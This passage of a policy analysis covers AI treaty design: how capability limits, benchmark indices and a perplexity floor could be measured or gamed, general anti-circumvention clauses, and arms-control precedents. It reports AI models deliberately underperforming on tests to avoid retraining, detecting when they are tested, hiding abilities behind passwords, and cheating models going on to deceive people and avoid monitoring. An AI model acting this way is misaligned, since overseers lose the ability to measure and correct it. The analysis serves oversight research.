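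| Miotti–Wasil draft, Article II(4) | Human-level or highly dangerous AI | Yes, but it requires no test | Only if a state can predict the result |
| MIRI draft, Article I | Superintelligence, or activities that advance towards it | Yes, but it requires no test | Yes |
| MIRI draft, Article IV(2)(e) | Worrisome capabilities or behaviour | No | Yes |
| MIRI draft, Article XIII | Test results | No | No, it affects later runs |
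| Aguirre proposal | Strength in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Yes, if the developer classifies the model honestly | Yes, if the developer expects strength in all three |

Negotiators could close much of the gap by making the duty to test depend on where a model runs instead of how it was trained. Inspectors could test every new model that appears in a monitored data centre, and download and test any model that a developer publishes. Automated tests take little computing time. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 wrote 10,000 tokens on each of 10,000 questions, one eight-chip server could finish in about two hours at the speed DeepSeek has reported. A private model running on 16 or fewer H100s would still go untested.

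### What tests can show

Developers can forecast a model's average error on text quite well. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. But OpenAI also reported that earlier models had got worse at one reasoning test as they grew, and that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Such forecasts work for abilities already measured in smaller models, so developers can't use them to rule out new abilities.

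Testers can also miss an ability that a model already has. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave an OpenAI model arithmetic word problems, and it solved 17.7%. When they added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer, it solved 78.7%. Developers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out what a model can do. Thorough elicitation often includes some fine-tuning, which counts as post-training under the MIRI draft. However, the Technical Body can exempt safety evaluations from the training limits.

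Models sometimes do worse on tests on purpose. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and told it, in an accompanying document, that a score above 50% would lead to retraining to remove the ability. The model's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. A treaty that pauses training after a high score creates much the same incentive, and future models will probably have been trained on the treaty's text.

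Models may also detect that they are being tested. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript of a test and one of real use, would identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Fine-tuning can uncover some abilities that a model hides during testing. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover the hidden ability. However, the method needs good examples, and testers may have none for a task that no person can do.

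Testing for some dangerous abilities also requires experiments with people. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. If 10% succeed alone and 20% succeed with the model, the testers need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few evaluators could run a test this large for every model.

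A high score shows that a model has the ability, while a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

Outside testers also depend on what the developer lets them publish. In its assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, METR could report its main conclusions freely and say which of them relied on redacted evidence. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. Even with access to the redacted evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. An inspector from a rival government would see similar trade secrets and have far more reason to pass them on.

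### Combined benchmark scores

Any one benchmark covers a narrow set of tasks, and models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine many of them, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and fits them so that

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models that never took the same test can therefore be compared on one scale, and inspectors can watch for a sudden rise in the trend as a sign of faster progress. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

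The index is less suitable as a legal limit. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147 points, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, a range equal to nearly three months of progress at 14 points a year. o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the index, so a limit of 148 would make it legal by Epoch AI's calculation and illegal by Anthropic's. The size of a point also depends on the formula, so a gain from 140 to 150 need not be as large in practice as one from 130 to 140.

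Epoch AI warns that developers can train for high scores on particular benchmarks, which makes some models look better than they are. Under a treaty, a developer near the capability limit would instead want low scores and would prefer benchmarks on which its model does badly, so the treaty couldn't rely on scores that developers choose to report.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

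In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a yardstick that needs no exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Its logarithm is the average error per token:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. If a model always assigns that token a probability of 1/2, its log-perplexity is ln 2, or about 0.69. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would set a minimum log-perplexity for all models.

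Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross one until they could monitor models well enough. For example, they might first need a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Pachocki also expects models to become better at noticing when they are being tested.

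Eight days later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, turned the idea into two principles. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the piece, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki's version, which at least gives a range of values. But a limit defined relative to people could rise if AI tools make people more capable.

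OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on code from its internal software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity had been falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026. A drop from GPT-4o's level of about 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and 15 months at the new one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

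Perplexity's main advantage for a treaty is that it measures the result of pre-training. A developer with better algorithms reaches the perplexity floor with less compute, so nobody has to guess the yearly gain in efficiency or renegotiate the figure. Splitting a pre-training run or changing the number format wouldn't get a developer around the floor. Developers can also forecast perplexity before a run and track it throughout, which they can't do with most capability tests.

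Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two more of Anthropic's concerns: a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and they could use the delay to find better ways to train models. Lorica also picks out the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, which have almost the same perplexity although o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. That is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. A Chinese summary of the reply, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*,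 gives figures for two more OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable by 12 points. Similarly, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training.

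Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a perplexity floor would come too late to prevent this. Shifting effort to reinforcement learning might also make matters worse, because it can teach models to cheat. The Chinese summary cites Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring.

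A perplexity limit is also easy to game, because a developer only has to make a model look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler defect would also work. If a model gave the right token a one-in-a-billion chance at one position in every hundred, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.2, enough to move it from 0.70 back to GPT-4o's level. Auditors could look for such defects in the code and training data, or retrain the model briefly to remove them. They would have more trouble with a company that, for ordinary technical reasons, trained its models to do something other than predict the next token.

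Even honest companies need a common unit for measuring error. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models make the same total error of 1,200 on a document, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their log-perplexities would be 0.92 and 0.71, and the second is right at the edge of Pachocki's window. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead removes the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would not be hard. The parties would also need a shared test text that stays out of everyone's training data, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could provide. Pachocki doesn't say who would judge compliance.

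### Limiting compute or capability first

A treaty could make capability the main limit and use compute only to decide which models to test. It would then allow harmless large models and, if the tests were good enough, catch dangerous small ones. But training a large model would no longer be a breach in itself. Inspectors who found a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to show that the model was, or was about to become, too capable, whereas under a compute cap they only have to show the size of the run. They would also have to rely on tests in which the developer had a strong incentive to make the model underperform.

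Critics of capability limits also worry about progress that developers make but don't use. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that companies would keep improving their algorithms while they waited at the limit, and that the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole the results. Larsen and colleagues share the worry but still favour a perplexity limit over none, because the delay has some value and the limit may be permanent. They add that almost every way of slowing AI builds up some kind of reserve. A training cap does too, which is one reason the MIRI draft also restricts research.

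Stein-Perlman would rather limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, as Larsen and Dean propose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define that work. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, so they would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They also treat activities that need little computation as negligible. That may be reasonable for slowing a large company by a year, but it is risky for a treaty meant to last decades, since about half of the inventions in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. A company with a million H100s would need less than a thousandth of one percent of them for such an invention.

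Any capability limit also needs a condition for raising it. Pachocki's example of such a condition is a single advance in monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring much more, including a multi-year record of solving problems in keeping AI under control, expert agreement that the methods work, and protection against misuse. The Miotti–Wasil draft would let its future agency lift the moratorium if there were "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to obtain strong evidence of that kind.

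The evidence favours keeping compute as the main limit and using capability tests only to tighten it. A high score on a listed ability would pause the run or restrict the model's use, however little compute went into it. A run above the cap would never be allowed because of a low score, so a developer couldn't get a larger run by hiding what its model can do. It could still avoid a pause by hiding those abilities, so inspectors would need the right to retrain a copy of the model before accepting a low score.

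Perplexity would be more useful to such a treaty as a measurement than as a limit. Inspectors could estimate a model's expected perplexity from the compute, data and approved techniques declared for its training run, then compare that estimate with the measured perplexity. If the model predicts text much better than expected, the developer may have used an unapproved algorithm, undeclared compute or the outputs of a stronger model. Repeating the comparison over several years would show how fast algorithms were improving, which the parties would need to know to lower the cap on a schedule.

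## General clauses against circumvention

A treaty can also forbid circumvention in general terms. A general clause can cover methods that nobody had thought of when the parties signed, which a specific rule, such as one that adds related training runs together, would miss. However, the parties then have to argue about whether the clause applies to a particular method.

### Purpose, effect and intent

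The proof required depends on the kind of clause. Suppose the owner of an old model trains it in a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each too small to report under the MIRI draft.

- A clause based on purpose forbids conduct that defeats the reason for a limit. The drafters capped post-training to prevent large modifications of old models, so a hundred runs that together make a large modification would be a breach.
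- A clause based on effect compares results. The runs total 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the post-training cap, and the owner's reasons don't matter.
- A clause based on intent applies only if the owner split the training to stay under the limit. A company that updated its model every week for two years could reach the same total innocently.

Intent is the hardest of these to prove, but drafters can make this easier. Since 2017 many tax treaties have denied a benefit if it is "reasonable to conclude" that obtaining it was one of the main purposes of a transaction. Officials can infer the purpose from the facts, without an admission.

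### The presumption of aim in the MIRI draft

Neither of the two treaty texts plainly prohibits circumvention. Scher and colleagues come closest in Article I, which bars activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". The last five words weaken the ban because other articles describe the dangerous activities largely through thresholds, and Article IV expressly allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. An accused state would reply that the agreement can't prohibit in one article what it permits in another.

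It would be hard to prove that a training run was meant to lead to superintelligence, so Article II, paragraph 2(a) creates a presumption. AI development "shall be assumed" to have that aim if it both lacks explicit authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body and violates the limits in Article IV. A secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP meets both conditions, but the hundred small runs don't, because none of them violates a limit if each counts separately. The presumption therefore makes an existing breach more serious but doesn't apply to conduct that stays within the limits.

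Article XII permits sabotage or military action, as a last resort, against activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" in violation of the agreement. If a university misjudged its compute and exceeded the cap by 5% without authorisation, the other parties would have to presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. The draft doesn't specify whether a state can rebut this presumption.

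The MIRI draft bans particular kinds of evasion, such as breaking up chip clusters or hiding activities from satellites, which makes it harder to argue that the rest of the text implies a general duty not to circumvent the treaty.

The Miotti–Wasil draft calls its thresholds a "proxy" for what a model can do, which would help a state argue that they should be interpreted according to their purpose. But Article XI lets states adopt their own rules based on other criteria, such as test scores, which suggests that the treaty's thresholds concern only compute.

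Aguirre's essay has no treaty articles, but its accounting rule partly serves the purpose of a general clause based on effect, because a developer who invents a new way to split training has to justify leaving part of it out of the count.

### Precedents in arms control

The clearest precedent is Article XII of *SALT II* (1979), a treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Each side agreed "not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", whether "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The article doesn't define circumvention or mention intent.

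The wording also left unsettled whether the clause restricted weapons transfers to allies. An earlier version, the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), had one article on circumvention and another on transferring weapons to other countries, but only the circumvention article was kept. By late 1977, European governments were worried that the treaty would stop the United States from sharing cruise missile technology with them, according to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*. The American government told its NATO allies in 1979 that the clause only stated a duty that every treaty implies and would not disturb existing cooperation. The Soviet government reportedly thought the clause did restrict such transfers.

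The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty, 1972) had a narrower clause based mainly on effect. The treaty limited the weapons and radars that each superpower could use to shoot down the other's long-range missiles. A party could have evaded those limits by upgrading its ordinary air defences, so Article VI forbade giving other equipment "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or testing it in that role.

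Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a party that objected to an upgrade had to show what the upgraded system could do, but not why the other side had made it. Negotiators didn't agree on numerical limits until 1997. An interceptor that flew at no more than 3 kilometres a second would be acceptable if its owner tested it only against targets with a speed of up to 5 kilometres a second and a range of up to 3,500 kilometres. That agreement never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

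Because some toxic chemicals are also useful, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under it, a waterworks can store chlorine, but an army can't put it in bombs. The Novichok nerve agent used to poison Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 was a chemical weapon under this definition, even though it was not on any of the convention's lists of controlled chemicals.

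The reference to types and quantities makes the criterion easier to enforce than a pure test of intent. An inspector who finds far more of a chemical than a factory needs has evidence of a breach without knowing what the owner intended.

### A warship below the limit

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for strict numerical limits, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But Japan met one of the treaty's limits only in form. The treaty allowed Japan 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers, but defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. In 1929 Japan began building the *Ryūjō*, a carrier designed at about 8,000 tons so that it would not count towards the total, however many aircraft it carried.

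The naval powers closed the gap in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which redefined a carrier as any surface warship built to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". During construction of the *Ryūjō*, Japan added a second hangar, which doubled the planned number of aircraft to 48 but made the light hull top-heavy, so the navy had to start rebuilding the ship in 1934.

But the London treaty also sorted cruisers by the size of their guns, and Japan had used up its allowance of ships with guns above 6.1 inches. It built four *Mogami*-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, in mountings designed so that the guns could easily be replaced later. After the treaty limits expired at the end of 1936, Japan replaced the fifteen guns on each ship with ten 8-inch guns.

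The Washington treaty's definition of a carrier took eight years to correct, which would be a long time in AI. A general clause against circumvention would have given Britain and the United States grounds to object in 1929, before Japan built the ship. I doubt this would have stopped Japan, because the treaty had no body that could rule on the objection.

### What treaty law supplies by default

International law provides some protection against circumvention even if a treaty doesn't mention it. Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Article 31 requires them to interpret its words by their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". China has joined the convention. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

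These rules help most when the wording is ambiguous. The MIRI draft's phrase "any computational process" could mean each of the hundred runs or all of them together. Since the agreement's purpose is to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, Article 31 favours counting them together. The owner could reply that another aim in the preamble is to "preserve access to the benefits" of AI, and that Article IV lets people do small runs freely. The drafters' commentary would support the first reading, but it would carry little legal weight unless the negotiating governments adopted it.

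In 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had acted to deprive a friendship treaty of its object and purpose by attacking Nicaraguan territory and imposing a trade embargo. A state can therefore be in the wrong for defeating a treaty's purpose. But in another case brought by Nicaragua two years later, the court said that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". A state could cite the 1988 ruling to defend training that an AI treaty's text plainly permits.

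Treaty law also covers the time between signature and entry into force. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this duty applied to both sides under SALT II, which the US Senate never approved. The duty would matter for the MIRI draft, which lets people keep running any model that exists when the agreement takes effect. A signatory that rushed through a training run of 10^27 FLOP in the month before that date would comply with the agreement's wording but arguably breach Article 18.

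### A medical model with general abilities

The case is harder when the developer has permission. Article IV, paragraph 4 of the MIRI draft lets the Technical Body exempt medical technology from the training limits, though either Council member can veto the exemption. Suppose the Technical Body allows a group of hospitals to train a diagnostic model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap. The model is excellent at diagnosis, but it also writes software and designs experiments well.

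That result wouldn't necessarily be suspicious. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run needs about 3.2 trillion tokens. PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, would supply perhaps 80 billion of them, or less than 3%. Patient records could add many more, but the hospitals would probably still need a lot of ordinary text. General ability also helps with medicine. In 2023, Microsoft researchers got GPT-4 to answer 90.2% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through prompting alone, while Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, scored 86.5%.

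| Kind of clause | Result for the hospitals' model |
|---|---|
| MIRI draft's presumption of aim | Doesn't apply, because the Technical Body authorised the run |
| Duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose | Arguable, since the treaty aims to stop general progress but also to preserve benefits |
| Ban based on effect | Breach, if the model is as capable as one from a prohibited run |
| Ban based on intent | Legal, unless the hospitals used medicine as a pretext for a larger run |
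| General purpose criterion | Legal while the data, compute and use fit the medical purpose |

A ban based on effect would make the medical exemption nearly useless, because most models of this size trained on ordinary text would have general abilities. If the ban were based on intent instead, the hospitals could train a model in good faith and then use it for anything.

A version of the general purpose criterion works best for an exemption that lets hospitals train a diagnostic model. If trials showed that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP diagnosed patients just as accurately, the hospitals would have to explain why they wanted six times as much compute. If they later rented the model to a company for AI research, the exemption would not cover that use. The criterion can't remove the model's general abilities, though, so the exemption should also require capability tests and bar the hospitals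 from publishing the parameters.

### Vagueness, abuse and chilled research

A duty not to "circumvent" is arguably too vague to obey, because every efficient developer tries to get more from limited compute and a rival could call almost any success circumvention. Drafters can reduce this vagueness by adding numbers and examples to the general words, as SALT II did in other articles. It defined a "significant increase" in test launchers as 15% or more, and counted a missile as a new type if its length, diameter or weight differed from an existing one's by more than 5%.

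Even numerical limits can be disputed. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based long-range missile. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second, the SS-25. The Soviet government called it a modernised SS-13, and the two sides disagreed about how much payload the older missile could carry. President Reagan said he would have to decide "whether we join them in violating the restraints", according to *Treaties*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times opinion article.

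A standing forum can settle some of these arguments privately. The earlier SALT I agreement banned new launchers for long-range missiles, but American officials saw the Soviet Union digging new silos. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists this among the alleged breaches of the agreement. Soviet officials told a joint commission that the silos were for launch control, and by 1977 the United States had accepted the explanation. Article XI of the MIRI draft similarly lets any party raise an "ambiguous" situation. The other state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

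A state can also appeal to a treaty's purpose to loosen its limits. The ABM Treaty banned the development of space-based defences, but defined a defence system as "currently consisting of" missiles, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D called for talks on limits if someone created systems based on "other physical principles", according to the nonprofit NTI. In 1985 the Reagan administration concluded that the treaty allowed the parties to develop and test space-based lasers. Koplow's *Constitutional Bait and Switch* includes this among four case studies of American governments reinterpreting arms treaties. A general clause based on purpose would give both cautious and ambitious governments more grounds for reinterpreting a treaty.

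Abuse of a general clause against circumvention would be most dangerous under Article XII of the MIRI draft, because a party with "credible evidence" may take forceful action without waiting for the Executive Council to find a breach. If the duty not to circumvent were in Article I or IV, a rival could cite a disputed set of fine-tuning runs as grounds for a strike. Negotiators should put the duty in a separate article and leave it off Article XII's list of articles whose violation permits such action. The first remedy could be to count the runs together and stop further training.

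Researchers might also avoid lawful research for fear of breaking a rule they can't interpret. This is a serious objection to a vague criminal law, which American courts might strike down anyway. The objection is weaker against a duty that binds only governments, because each government would still have to pass a specific law before it could punish anyone. The Technical Body could also rule on doubtful plans in advance, as its Research Controls division already would for restricted research. A ruling should protect only developers who disclosed their whole plan.

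### Vetoes over findings of breach

The United States and China are the only initial members of the MIRI draft's Executive Council, and each can veto any finding of breach. They are also the two states most able to circumvent the treaty, yet neither could be found in breach without its own consent, while every other party could. A broad duty not to circumvent the treaty would worsen this inequality by giving the Council more discretion over whom to accuse.

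Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects the two countries' power, since no agreement would work without both. SALT II had no neutral judge either, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted to one breach under a similar arrangement in the ABM Treaty. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inside Soviet territory, where the treaty didn't allow early-warning radars. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking spacecraft, then conceded the violation in 1989. The treaty's precise rule about location helped, because anyone could find the radar on a map, whereas breaches of a general clause are rarely that easy to show.

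Negotiators could weaken the veto without abolishing it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. An AI treaty could use the same rule once its council had more than two members. Until then, the Director-General could publish the evidence. Article XIII already allows the release of detailed test information when doing so may reduce the risk of extinction. Neither the United States nor China could dismiss the Director-General alone, because dismissal also requires consensus, but either could block a second term.

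### What a duty not to circumvent would add

Even if it couldn't be enforced, an express duty not to circumvent the cap would make circumvention harder to defend. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the parties can't switch off each other's AI infrastructure and argues that they would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under the present text, a state that split its training into a hundred runs, each below the cap, could say that it had kept its word, but under the duty it would also have to justify the split.

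The duty not to circumvent the treaty would also give inspectors legal grounds to refuse the fourth of ten related runs after approving the first three. If it included SALT II's wording on circumvention through other states, it would cover a government that sent a developer's work to a country outside the agreement. The MIRI draft's existing ban on assistance covers only research.

A general clause against circumvention should also apply to the conditions for lifting the cap. Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into meeting such conditions "irrespective of the intent behind" them. For example, if the condition were a good score on a set of safety tests, companies could train a model to pass those tests without making it safe.

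A general clause could forbid any party to combine permitted activities, alone or through others, to produce a model that it would be forbidden to train in a single run. The Technical Body could then add those activities together, while fully disclosed projects with an exemption would remain legal. The clause would have to expressly override the permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP, or a state would cite that permission in its defense. It would not cover a better algorithm used in one ordinary run, because the developer would not have combined permitted activities. Since nobody has to report the small runs, the other parties would usually learn of them only from whistleblowers or intelligence agencies.
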